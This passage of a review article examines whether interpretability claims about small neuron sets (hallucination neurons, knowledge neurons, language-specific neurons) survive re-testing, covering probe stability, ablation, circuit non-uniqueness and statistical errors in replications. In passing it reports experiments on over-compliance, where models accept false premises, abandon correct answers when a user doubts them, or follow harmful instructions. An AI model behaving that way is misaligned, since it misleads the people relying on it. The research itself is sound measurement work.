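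A high score is easier to over-read. If neuron A is always slightly less noisy than its near-copy B, the lasso will return A every time, with perfect stability, and B would still do almost as well. It also matters what the researchers varied. *NeST* (2026), which selects "safety neurons" with a probe, reports an average overlap of 76.8% between random seeds. That run kept the data fixed, so it measures only the randomness of training the probe. (A separate comparison used two sets of harmful prompts, and *NeST* calls the selection stable there too.)

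One popular way to get a stable list is to run the search many times and keep only the variables it selects often. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, do this on random subsamples and show that it can limit false discoveries. But when neurons are duplicates, the selections are divided among them, so each is selected less often. In the apology example, each of the 50 neurons appears in about 20% of the runs. A 60% cutoff would leave the final list empty, even though every run found all ten groups.

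Faletto and Bien saw this in a simulation with ten near-copies of a strong signal and ten weaker variables. The copies ranked below many of the weaker variables, even though any one copy was a better predictor. They suggest counting how often the search selects at least one member of each correlated cluster. Each apology group would then score 100%, and the paper would report ten groups instead of ten neurons. I think the group is the right unit for such a claim, provided the members of each cluster are highly correlated.

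### Two pathways, one output

Ablation can sometimes separate correlated neurons, by showing that later layers use one and ignore the other. It has more trouble when they use both. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example, in which the input X is 0 or 1, neurons A and B both copy it, and the output Y is 1 if either neuron is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

A common test of an explanation keeps the neurons it names, sets the others to zero and checks whether the output stays the same. Suppose two neurons, A and B, can be swapped without changing the network, and the test is passed by keeping A, B or both. Preferring the shortest explanation rules out naming both, but leaves A and B tied. Because the two are interchangeable, a rule that treats them alike can't break the tie.

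Zeroing one neuron at a time makes both look useless, because the other still produces the right output. This isn't self-repair, since each neuron was already sufficient and no other part of the model changes to compensate for the loss. Zeroing both neurons breaks the output, so researchers who compared all the results would suspect redundancy, but those who stopped at the first perfect score would credit the behavior to neuron A alone.

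What settles the matter is switching a neuron *on* when the input is 0. The real network then outputs 1, whichever neuron it is.

| Explanation | Passes the ablation test? | Prediction when A is forced to 1 | Prediction when B is forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | Yes | 1 (right) | 0 (wrong) |
| B alone | Yes | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| A and B | Yes | 1 (right) | 1 (right) |

Only "A and B" remains. The company could similarly take a message that normally gets an ordinary reply, set one neuron to the level it usually has during apologies, and then repeat this with neurons not on the list.

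Switching neurons on isn't always the better test. If the output required both neurons to be 1, zeroing either would change it, but switching on only one would do nothing. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidates.

An explanation is identifiable if it alone does best among a chosen set of candidates on a chosen set of tests. In this example, three candidates tie on the ablation test, and running it on a million more inputs would not break the tie. Adding the two switch-on tests makes the explanation identifiable. When a tie remains, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all the tied explanations, which here would mean saying that either pathway is enough.

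### Counting the explanations

In very small networks, researchers can check every candidate circuit. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's output perfectly. They found an average of 536 ways to read the neurons in each of the 85 as logic gates such as AND and OR.

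They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and searching the network for parts that behaved like either algorithm's steps under intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So even a fairly demanding causal test could not determine which algorithm the network ran, or where.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network had exactly one interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates, presumably because the network had less spare capacity.

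I wouldn't carry these counts over to language models. Apart from the noise added in training, XOR has only four possible inputs, so a circuit has to give the correct output in very few cases. Two circuits that differ by one connection also count as separate explanations. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, but those layers were tiny too.

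Some direct evidence comes from language models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined groups of neurons like those reported in papers, in models from three families, and tested every subset of each group. More than one subset was often sufficient when the model was unsure of its answer, and less often when it was confident. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also reports non-unique circuits in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters.

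*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a large network contains so many possible circuits that some with little in common will produce nearly the same output. If the model's answer scores well above the alternatives, the small difference in output won't change the answer. This doesn't show that the usual search methods will find such circuits, only that they exist.

### How much do circuits change between runs?

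In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured how unstable circuit discovery is in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They used EAP-IG and related methods, which score the connections between components, on three tasks: completing sentences with the right name, matching verbs to subjects, and choosing a year later than a given one.

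The average Jaccard overlap between circuits was 0.56 across 100 bootstrap resamples, 0.79 between newly generated datasets, and 0.80 between paraphrased prompts. New data changed the circuits less than resampling the old data did, which seems odd. Part of the reason may be that each resample contains fewer distinct examples. The averages also cover different tasks, since the verb task had no paraphrases.

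Much of the instability comes from noise in the scores. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of a connection varied between prompts by about half its average size. With the faster gradient-based estimates, the variation was often larger than the average. A cutoff on these averages determines which connections are kept, so small changes in the averages can produce different circuits.

The choice of settings could matter even more. For the year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, they tried seven configurations, and six gave circuits that disagreed with the full model on 19% to 20% of prompts. But one of those six had an overlap of only 0.09 with the most central circuit. This is close to the apology example, with equal performance and almost no overlap.

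The lowest overlap, 0.07, came from the name task, but I think it deserves less attention. All seven circuits there differed from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so they were poor explanations. On the verb task, the overlaps were between 0.53 and 1.

Méloux and colleagues caution that instability doesn't prove non-identifiability. Better estimates or more data might reduce the instability, but A and B would remain equally good however much data we collected.

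### Does it matter?

A pragmatist can reply that an explanation only has to be useful. If the company wants a detector, any of the 9.8 million lists will do. Scientists sometimes accept more than one account of the same thing. Méloux and colleagues mention classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions.

That is right for detection as long as the neurons within each group stay correlated. If they stop being correlated on new messages, some lists will fail where others don't.

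A realist holds that the network runs one particular algorithm and that the aim is to find it. This makes non-uniqueness a more serious problem, because the evidence has to rule out the other candidates. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts the realist's goal as legitimate but requires identifiability before anyone claims to have reached it.

The localization claim "these neurons, and not others" is false if another set does the same job, even if the first set is useful. This is true whichever side of that debate is right.

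## Did the "hallucination neurons" survive re-testing?

Gao and colleagues published *H-Neurons* in December 2025, and two other groups re-tested it in 2026. Vaddi and Vaddi reported their results in April, in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, and Cavus and colleagues followed in September. Related studies of medical questions and fake citations came out in the same months. Together, these studies provide evidence on all three kinds of claim, and the evidence supports some more than others.

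### The original study

For each of six models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, Gao and colleagues searched for the neurons as follows:

1. They asked the model questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA, ten times each. They kept 1,000 questions that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always got wrong without admitting that it didn't know.
2. GPT-4o marked the tokens that contained the actual answer, such as the name of a city.
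3. They computed every neuron's contribution at each token, then averaged it over the answer tokens and, separately, over the rest of the reply.
4. They trained a probe with an L1 penalty to distinguish the answer tokens of wrong replies from everything else, including the answer tokens of correct replies.
5. They kept the neurons with positive weights and named them H-neurons.

The contribution score, called CETT, is

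contribution = |a| × ‖v‖ / ‖h‖

where |a| × ‖v‖ is the length of the vector that the neuron adds (its activation times its output weights) and h is the output of the whole feed-forward block at that token. If a neuron adds a vector of length 1 and the block's output has length 20, the neuron's score is 0.05.

Fewer than 0.1% of neurons got a positive weight. In Mistral-7B, the probe then classified 78.4% of new trivia answers correctly, compared with 61.7% for a probe on random neurons. That advantage is large, but the probe on random neurons also did clearly better than guessing. The method failed in some tests. On questions about invented people and things, the probe for Llama-3.1-8B scored 43.1%, compared with 50.6% for a probe on random neurons.

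To test the causal claim, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. They measured over-compliance, their term for accepting a false premise, believing a misleading text, dropping a correct answer when the user doubts it, and following harmful instructions. Turning the neurons up generally made the models more compliant. They argue that making up an answer is also over-compliance, because the model gives the user an answer rather than the truth.

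The original study also concluded that the neurons form before a model learns to follow instructions. The probes still worked on the base models, and instruction tuning had changed the neurons' weights less than average in most models. The weight comparison needs a control for size, because the contribution score favors neurons with large output weights, and the same update changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Neither re-test examined when the neurons form.

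### Does the detector work on other questions?

Vaddi and Vaddi trained a separate sparse probe for each of six tasks in five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then tested every probe on every task. The table shows AUROCs averaged over the five models.

| Task | Probe trained on the same task | Probe trained on trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | 0.861 | 0.861 |
| Choosing the right legal holding out of five | 0.796 | 0.582 |
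| Classifying the sentiment of financial news | 0.811 | 0.617 |
| Multiple-choice science questions | 0.802 | 0.604 |
| Judging whether an action is morally acceptable | 0.846 | 0.634 |
| Finding vulnerable computer code | 0.585 | 0.510 |

Across all tasks, the probes averaged 0.783 on their own task and 0.563 on the others. The paper calls this a 28% loss of discriminative power, which is the drop divided by the full 0.783. But guessing would score 0.5, so the probes lost 78% of their advantage over guessing.

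Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains of knowledge have different hallucination neurons. But they counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, and in five of their six tasks the model picks from a short list. A model that calls a neutral headline positive has made a mistake without making up a fact.

In such tasks, a neuron can also predict mistakes by tracking which answer the model gives. Suppose a model labels 100 actions as wrong or acceptable. Ten are wrong, and the model labels those ten and 20 acceptable ones as wrong. All 20 mistakes are "wrong" labels, so a neuron that is active whenever the model gives that label predicts mistakes with an AUROC of 0.94. On a dataset where the model instead labels too many actions acceptable, the same neuron would score below 0.5. This might explain some of the paper's strangest results, such as a probe for code that scored 0.210 on moral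 judgments in one model. Vaddi and Vaddi interpret these scores as evidence that hallucination in one domain has the opposite neural signature to hallucination in another.

The type of task may matter more than the domain. Transfer was best between law and science (0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions), which the paper attributes to structured reasoning. But these were also the only two tasks with lettered multiple-choice questions or a similar format. When Cavus and colleagues tested a probe trained on trivia on BioASQ, a set of factual biomedical questions, it scored 0.868, compared with 0.811 on trivia, despite the large change of subject. *Readable but Not Controllable* kept the subject the same and changed the dataset. In three of its four models, a detector trained on medical exam questions scored between 0.49 and 0.54 on questions about medical research papers.

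Some of the transfer scores are noisy because the test sets had only 26 to 264 answers. In the smallest set, moral judgment in Llama-3.1-8B, the trivia probe scored 0.876 and the probe trained on moral judgments scored 0.805, but that difference means little with 26 answers. This noise should mostly cancel out over 150 transfers, so the average drop is more reliable than the scores for particular pairs of tasks.

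The paper also reports that 57 of 60 detectors beat chance on their own task after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. The 60 tests cover six tasks and five models, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In each test, Vaddi and Vaddi compared the real probe with 20 probes trained on shuffled labels, and reported a p-value of .000 when the real probe beat all 20. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) explains that reporting zero is a common mistake that understates the p-value by about 1/m, where m is the number of shuffles. With 20 shuffles, 1/m is 0.05, which equals the significance threshold.

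The correct calculation goes like this:

1. As with 20 control sets, the p-value can't go below 1/21, or 0.0476. All 57 detectors have this value.
2. The correction requires the 57th smallest of 60 p-values to be at most 57/60 × 0.05, or 0.0475.
3. The 57 detectors miss that cutoff by about 0.0001, and the remaining three have much higher p-values. None of the 60 results is significant.

However, six of the 60 tests are duplicates, because the model gave the same answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. Removing them leaves 54 tests, of which 52 have a p-value of 0.0476. The cutoff is then 52/54 × 0.05, or 0.0481, and all 52 pass. Removing six duplicates changes the result from no tests passing to 52 passing, which mainly shows that 20 shuffles were too few, though one more might have been enough. The paper's bootstrap confidence intervals are better evidence, and 55 of the 60 lie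 entirely above 0.5. Four of the five exceptions involve code.

**Detection in Gemma.** Cavus and colleagues stayed closer to the original study. They used Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version, with three sets of factual questions: TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, which contains web users' questions. The probes selected between two and nine neurons.

| Dataset | AUROC, Gemma 3 4B | AUROC, MedGemma 4B |
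|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 0.974 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open | 0.628 | 0.612 |

The scores for BioASQ are very high, and the labels may be part of the reason. Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect and labeled a question as hallucinated if none of its ten replies was correct. A question to which the model replied "I don't know" ten times would therefore count as a hallucination, although the original study excluded such cases. A probe that detects refusals would be scored as if it detected made-up facts. The size of this effect depends on how often the two models refused, which the paper doesn't report.

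Cavus and colleagues also say their detection results exceed the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the numbers aren't comparable. The original gap they quote for TriviaQA, 0.149, is the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of a probe on random neurons. Their own gap, 0.311, is an AUROC minus 0.5. The same probe's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy on the two kinds of answer) was 0.712, only 0.212 above guessing. A probe on random neurons would probably beat guessing too, as it did by 11.7 points in Mistral-7B in the original study. If it did so by the same amount here, the comparable gap would be about 0.10, smaller than the original.

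Even so, the detection part of the claim held up. Several groups have found that a few neurons can predict wrong answers to factual questions, including questions from datasets the probe wasn't trained on. The exact scores are less dependable. A second run on NQ-Open gave an AUROC of 0.702 instead of 0.628. The cutoff for labeling an answer as made up may also need to change for each new dataset. The BioASQ probe ranked trivia answers somewhat better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.626, but its balanced accuracy was 0.502, which is about chance.

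### Does changing the neurons change the answers?

If making up facts is a form of over-compliance, turning down the neurons should reduce it. Vaddi and Vaddi tried this in three models, with 200 new questions per task. Setting the neurons to zero raised the rate of wrong answers by 0.19 percentage points, or roughly seven answers in 3,600 (p = 0.32). Tripling their activations lowered the rate by 0.06 points. Changing random neurons had almost no effect.

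This is a fairly clear null result for wrong answers, but it doesn't contradict the original experiment, which measured something else. Most of the tasks were also poorly suited to detecting a small effect. The models always gave their most probable answer, so an intervention affected the results only if it changed which option was most probable. It could have made many wrong answers less likely without changing the results.

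Cavus and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. They scaled the selected neurons on 500 questions, repeated the experiment with five random seeds, and reported a statistically significant causal effect beyond that of random neurons. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Intervention | Gemma 3 4B on TriviaQA | MedGemma 4B on BioASQ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.486 |
| Selected neurons set to zero | 0.472 | 0.477 |
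| Selected neurons doubled | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Random neurons from the same layers | 0.482 | 0.504 |

The p-values, below 0.001 for Gemma and 0.026 for MedGemma, are for the difference between the first two rows. They are evidence that setting the selected neurons to zero had an effect, but not that it had a larger effect than changing random neurons would. In Gemma, changing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and changing the random ones lowered it by 1.4, a difference of one point, or five questions in 500. In MedGemma, changing the random neurons shifted accuracy by 1.8 points, twice as much as changing the selected ones, but in the opposite direction. The paper reports no test of either difference.

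The p-value for Gemma also seems to come from pooling the five runs. McNemar's test, which the paper uses, counts only the questions where the outcome changed. In a single run of 500, a net loss of 12 correct answers would give p < 0.001 only if no wrong answer became correct. If the runs reused the same questions, pooling them counts each question up to five times.

A bigger problem is that setting these neurons to zero produced fewer correct answers. If they cause a model to make things up, it should have produced more. One possible reason is that Cavus and colleagues kept every neuron with a nonzero weight, not just those with positive weights as the original study did. Their lists may therefore include neurons that are more active when the model is right. They also didn't test whether the interventions damaged the models in general, which they name as the most important next step.

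*Readable but Not Controllable* made the missing comparison with random neurons, using four models, three of them built for medicine, and four sets of medical questions. Steering the selected neurons changed the models' output by 0.012 on average, and steering random ones changed it by 0.008. The difference was 0.0042, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.0002 to 0.0096. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant effect after Holm's correction, and stronger steering didn't help. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 made-up answers, so they could easily have missed an effect. But the interval makes an average advantage of more than about 0.01 unlikely, at least for steering in a single layer.

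The most encouraging result comes from *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026), which studied invented references in Qwen2.5-32B. It looked for separate neurons for titles, authors, years, venues and DOIs (permanent identifiers of papers). To make the lists more stable, it used an elastic net and kept only neurons that the elastic net selected in more than 60% of 20 subsamples. This left 30 to 224 neurons per field, out of 1.77 million. The table shows how often each field was correct.

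| Field | No intervention | That field's neurons set to zero | Random neurons set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% |
| Venue | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% |

Accuracy improved for titles and authors, and the selected neurons did better than random ones in four of the five fields. But each condition asked for only about 100 references, so a title accuracy of 76% has a standard error of about four points, and a rise of 6.5 points could be luck. The direct comparison with random neurons gave p = 0.062. Oddly, switching off so few random neurons lowered title accuracy by 16 points, although random neurons had almost no effect in the experiment by Vaddi and Vaddi.

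Chen and colleagues found larger effects in the other direction. When they multiplied the title neurons by four, title accuracy fell from 76.3% to 4.7%. Accuracy also fell to zero on authors and 2.4% on DOIs, so the effect looks more like general damage to the model's recall than something specific to titles. The references still had the right format in 99% of cases, which rules out a complete breakdown in the model's output but not subtler damage.

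The strength of the causal evidence therefore depends on the behavior. The original evidence that the neurons affect over-compliance still stands, but it hasn't been replicated, because neither re-test measured over-compliance. For factual errors, nobody has convincingly shown that changing a few selected neurons does more than changing random ones. Gao and colleagues warn that simply turning the neurons up or down isn't enough to control hallucination effectively. They also chose the strength of the L1 penalty partly by how well the model did on TriviaQA with the neurons suppressed. A good TriviaQA score after suppression is therefore partly a product of that choice, unless it comes from questions that weren't used to make it.

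### Are these the hallucination neurons?

Cavus and colleagues propose five diagnostics for any claim that a short list of neurons is *the* location of a behavior:

1. **Correlation.** For each selected neuron, find the unselected neuron that correlates with it most strongly. It is a warning sign if more than about 30% have a partner with a correlation above 0.7, in either direction.
2. **Bootstrap stability.** Repeat the search on at least five resampled datasets. The average Jaccard overlap between the lists should be at least 0.7.
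3. **L1 against L2.** Train a second probe with an L2 penalty and take equally many of its top neurons. At least half of the original list should be among them.
4. **Control neurons.** Compare the effect of changing the selected neurons with that of changing random neurons from the same layers.
5. **Overlap between datasets and models.** Repeat the search on other data and other models. A Jaccard overlap near zero suggests that there is no shared mechanism.

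The results for the first three in Gemma 3 4B were poor. The TriviaQA list comes from a repeat of the search, which returned ten neurons instead of nine.

| Diagnostic | TriviaQA (10 neurons) | BioASQ (8 neurons) | NQ-Open (4 neurons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a highly correlated partner | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Bootstrap overlap | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
| Share of the L1 list in the L2 list | 10% | 25% | 0% |

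19 of the 22 selected neurons had a close partner, and only three appeared in the L2 lists. We would expect this because the lasso tends to pick one neuron from a group of near-copies.

Correlated neurons can cause all three failures, so the failures are less independent than they look. Part of the correlation may come from the contribution score, which divides the values for every neuron in a layer by the same number, the length of the block's output. This can make the scores of unrelated neurons rise and fall together. The paper doesn't report how many *unselected* neurons have a highly correlated partner. If most of them do, nearly any list of neurons would fail the first diagnostic.

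The bootstrap threshold is strict for short lists. If two lists of four neurons differ by one neuron, they share three of the five distinct neurons, an overlap of 0.6, and fail. BioASQ's 0.69 only narrowly misses the threshold. Cavus and colleagues describe their thresholds as practical guidelines rather than principled limits, which seems right.

The fifth diagnostic gave a mixed result. The lists for TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, those for TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and those for BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. According to the paper, two random lists would share four neurons with a probability of about 2 in 10¹⁷. But that calculation assumes that every neuron in the network is equally likely to be picked. Neurons that are highly active whenever the model answers a question would also appear on multiple lists, even if they had nothing to do with hallucination.

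One neuron, number 4146 in layer 16, appeared in Gemma's lists for both TriviaQA and BioASQ and in MedGemma's list for BioASQ. Cavus and colleagues suggest it as a target for further experiments, but they haven't yet tested the effect of switching off that neuron alone. MedGemma is closely related to Gemma, so finding the same neuron in both is weaker evidence than finding a counterpart in an unrelated model.

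Other studies point the same way as the diagnostics, and they don't depend on the same thresholds:

- When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained their probes with different random seeds, the lists had an average overlap of 0.47.
- In *Readable but Not Controllable*, an L1 probe on a single layer kept between 1,619 and 3,806 neurons, or 15% to 27% of the layer.
- The same paper ranked neurons both by their raw activation and by their contribution. The two top-50 lists had an overlap of only 0.01 to 0.04, yet probes on the two kinds of score had nearly the same AUROC.

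The most direct evidence comes from comparisons with random neurons. In the medical study, selected neurons clearly outperformed random ones only in sets of fewer than about 50, and random sets performed as well by about 300. *NeuroActiSep* compared larger sets of roughly 4,000 neurons on the same data it had used to rank them. Random sets did slightly better than the top-ranked neurons in all three models, for example 0.768 versus 0.753 in Llama-3-8B. The top-ranked neurons probably repeat much of the same information, while a random set covers more of it. The ranking was still somewhat informative, since the lowest-ranked neurons scored barely above 0.5.

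The strong form of the localization claim has failed, because many other neurons carry the same signal and a different search will often select different neurons.

Gao and colleagues don't seem to have replied publicly to either re-test, but their own code page already contains a hint of the same conclusion. There they recommend an L2 penalty to anyone who only wants a detector, because a probe that uses all the neurons is typically 1% to 3% more accurate than one restricted to the H-neurons.

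## Which other claims about small sets of neurons held up?

Hallucination neurons are a recent discovery, and researchers have had more time to re-test some older claims. Two of the best known are that a few neurons store each fact a model can recall, and that a small share of a model's neurons enables it to use each language.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai and colleagues looked for the neurons behind single facts in BERT. They gave the model sentences with a gap, such as "The capital of Canada is ___", and scored every neuron with a method called integrated gradients. The method raises one neuron's activation from zero to its real value w in small steps, and adds up how much the probability P of the right answer changes along the way:

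score = w × ∫ P′(γw) dγ = P(w) − P(0)

Here γ runs from 0 to 1, and P′ is the rate at which the probability changes with the activation. The score therefore equals how much the probability of the right answer falls when only that neuron's activation is set to zero.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same search in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* A neuron qualifies if it gets at least 20% of the highest score on at least 70% of the prompts. The researchers then raise or lower the 70% threshold until two to five neurons remain, so the method is set up to return a handful of neurons for any behavior.

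When Dai and colleagues set the selected neurons to zero, the right answer became less likely and the probabilities of other words hardly changed. The drop for the right answer is weak evidence, because they had selected the neurons using a score that identifies those whose removal lowers that probability. The small change for other words is more informative, since the score isn't calculated from their probabilities.

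Niu and colleagues tested whether the method finds knowledge in particular by applying it to grammar. In English, the determiners "this" and "that" go with singular nouns, and "these" and "those" go with plural ones. They searched BERT separately for each of 283 determiner-noun pairs, using 1,000 sentences per pair. One neuron turned up in every search involving "these" or "those". A different neuron turned up in 93% of the searches for "this" and 75% of those for "that". By Dai and colleagues' measures, grammar was about as localized as facts, and in the same upper layers.

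Zeroing the plural neuron also made "both" and "several" less likely, neither of which was used to find it. This is good causal evidence for a single neuron. But "scattered" also became less likely, even though it doesn't require a plural noun (English allows "scattered rioting" as well as "scattered showers"). Niu and colleagues infer that the neuron reflects which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

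Intervening on the neuron also rarely changed the outcome. BERT gave the right determiner a higher probability in 100% of the test pairs before the intervention and in 94.8% afterwards. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests by Yao and colleagues (2023), in which editing knowledge neurons produced the intended new answer 1.66% to 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons hold patterns of word use, not knowledge. Part of that dispute is about what "knowledge" means. There is stronger support for the narrower conclusion that a few neurons can change how likely an answer is, but the rest of the network usually determines the answer.

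### Does locating a fact help to edit it?

Meng and colleagues (2022) located facts in a different way. They added noise to the subject of a sentence until the model got the answer wrong, then restored one internal state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. The results pointed to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers, where their editing method, ROME, rewrites weights.

In the tests by Niu and colleagues, ROME produced the new answer 96% to 100% of the time, far more often than edits to knowledge neurons had. Success rates were much lower for reversed facts and synonyms. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain.

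A failed reversal shows that reliably changing one sentence is weak evidence of having found where a fact is stored. The edit may still have changed the right place, because a model could store the two directions separately.

Hase and colleagues (2023) had already reported mismatches between the results of this kind of tracing and the effects of ROME edits. They concluded that understanding a model's mechanism may not always help change its behavior. Niu and colleagues disagree, and blame the failures on editing only the feed-forward blocks when attention also helps recall facts. On either view, researchers can't use a successful edit to confirm a fact's location, or assume that a located fact will be easy to edit.

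A newer study casts doubt on whether the neurons are specific to individual facts. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) applied integrated gradients to the last feed-forward block of GPT-2 Small, using 20 factual prompts. Eight neurons were among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, even though the answers ranged from "Paris" to "Jupiter". Neurons that appear in the top 20 for almost every fact can't be where any particular fact is stored.

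Balogh also zeroed the top 20 neurons for each prompt, which raised the probability of the right answer by 8.0 percentage points on average. This is odd, because removing a high-scoring neuron should make the right answer less likely. Ranking neurons by the absolute size of their scores could explain the increase, since the list would then include neurons that make the right answer less likely. The experiment also covered only one layer of one small model, so it provides little evidence about BERT, the model in Dai and colleagues' claim.

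### Language-specific neurons

Tang and colleagues selected language-specific neurons by how often each neuron is active in each language. For every neuron, they computed the share of tokens with a positive activation in each language, divided these shares by their sum so that they add up to 1, and calculated the entropy:

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … )

Entropy is low when one language accounts for most of the activity. Suppose a neuron is active on 30% of French tokens and 1% of the tokens in each of six other languages. French then has a share of 0.83 and each other language 0.03, which gives an entropy of 0.75. A neuron equally active in all seven languages has an entropy of 1.95.

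This score ignores how large an activation is, and it treats all negative activations as "off". *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares whole distributions instead. For each neuron, it measures how much the activation distributions of each pair of languages overlap, from 0 (separate) to 1 (identical). It then splits the languages into the two groups that overlap least and keeps the neurons with the cleanest splits. Each neuron is labeled with the languages in its smaller group, which can be one language or several.

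The table shows how much the paper's changes to a language's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B raised the loss on Wikipedia text in that language. "Shifted" means each neuron was set to its average value for the other languages.

| Language | Entropy neurons, zeroed | Distribution neurons, zeroed | Entropy neurons, shifted | Distribution neurons, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.004 | 0.011 | 0.004 | 1.466 |
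| French | 0.121 | 0.297 | 0.141 | 1.208 |
| Japanese | 1.724 | 0.834 | 2.169 | 1.596 |
| Chinese | 0.280 | 0.006 | 0.332 | 0.009 |

The new method found English-specific neurons that zero ablation alone would miss. Their average values on English text are generally close to zero, and 70% are negative, so setting the neurons to zero changes little. Shifting them to their usual values in other languages made the correct token about a quarter as likely.

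The shift favors the new method because it moves each neuron across the same gap used to select it. The comparison with shifted random neurons, described earlier, rules out the simplest version of that objection. The pattern also held in four other models, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

The apparent failure in the Chinese row is a problem with the label. Of the neurons the new method found for Chinese, 93% also belonged to other languages, most often Japanese, and only 27 belonged to Chinese alone. Shifting the 232 neurons that Chinese and Japanese share raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese, so it would have been wrong to call them "Chinese neurons".

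The two methods also selected largely different neurons. Entropy selected 4,587 single-language neurons and the new method 2,972, with 989 in common, a Jaccard overlap of 0.15. Shifting the neurons selected by only one method still hurt the target language more than the others, and this was true for both methods. So each method missed some neurons that matter for a language.

The effect carried over to a reading test with 900 questions per language. Shifting a language's neurons lowered accuracy in that language by 4.9 points on average and left accuracy in the others almost unchanged. To test for damage in other languages, the paper pooled the results of all the interventions, so the same question in one language could count up to six times. The paper acknowledges that this pseudo-replication overstates significance. The error does little harm to the main claim, because 10 of the 12 pooled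 tests still found no significant change and the one significant loss was 0.15 points.

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, object that a neuron can be active in a language without being needed for it. They use relevance propagation, which divides the model's output score among the neurons according to their contributions, working back layer by layer. They select neurons whose contributions in one language come mostly from rare, very large values, then set those neurons to zero. The table shows LLaMA2-7B's accuracy on a multiple-choice test in each language.

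| Neurons set to zero | English | Chinese | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 34.7% | 37.2% |
| English neurons | 34.8% | 28.0% | 28.1% |
| Vietnamese neurons | 35.2% | 28.2% | 22.3% |
| Chinese neurons | 43.7% | 33.1% | 33.4% |
| Random neurons, as many as for Chinese | 43.8% | 31.7% | 36.0% |

Each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. Zeroing the English neurons removed 53% of the model's advantage over guessing in English, 69% in Chinese and 75% in Vietnamese. By that measure, the English neurons mattered least for English, which doesn't fit Le and Li's reading of the results as selective damage. The Vietnamese neurons look more specific, since zeroing them removed the whole advantage in Vietnamese and about half of it in English.

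For Chinese, the random neurons did more damage to the target language than the selected ones. They also scored higher on the paper's own measure of selectivity (0.15 compared with 0.08), despite the paper's claim that the new method consistently beats random neurons. Entropy neurons did worse than random ones in all three languages.

The better evidence for language-specific neurons therefore comes from the distribution study, which used a more natural intervention and measured its effect on ordinary text. The study also cites negative results on the usefulness of such neurons from Mondal and colleagues (2025), who tried to use them to transfer skills between languages.

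### Class-selective units in image networks

Researchers who study image networks had a similar argument some years earlier. Many units in these networks respond much more to some classes of image than to others, for example more to cats than to cars. It seemed natural to assume that the networks recognize those classes mainly through these class-selective units.

In 2020, Morcos and Leavitt's *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* examined why this idea had failed, drawing partly on their own experiments. Morcos and colleagues had switched off single units in 2018 and found that selective units were no more important than units with no obvious preference, and perhaps less. Networks with more selective units also did no better on new images, and sometimes did worse.

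Amjad and colleagues confirmed the result for single units, but when they switched off many units together, selectivity seemed mildly helpful. The likely reason is redundancy among the units.

Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to develop selective units, because the rest of the network was trained with them present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore trained networks with a penalty on class selectivity. The networks still performed well with much less selectivity, and some performed better. In a follow-up, less selective networks were also more robust to corrupted images.

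This is strong evidence that image networks don't need class-selective units, but weaker evidence that an ordinary network doesn't use the ones it has, since a network trained under a penalty may solve the task differently.

Morcos and Leavitt praise a study of image generators by Bau and colleagues (2019), who found small sets of units that control whether objects such as windows or people appear in the picture. Bau and colleagues changed the units and checked whether the output changed in a particular way, instead of inferring a unit's importance from what it responds to.

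### Keystone neurons

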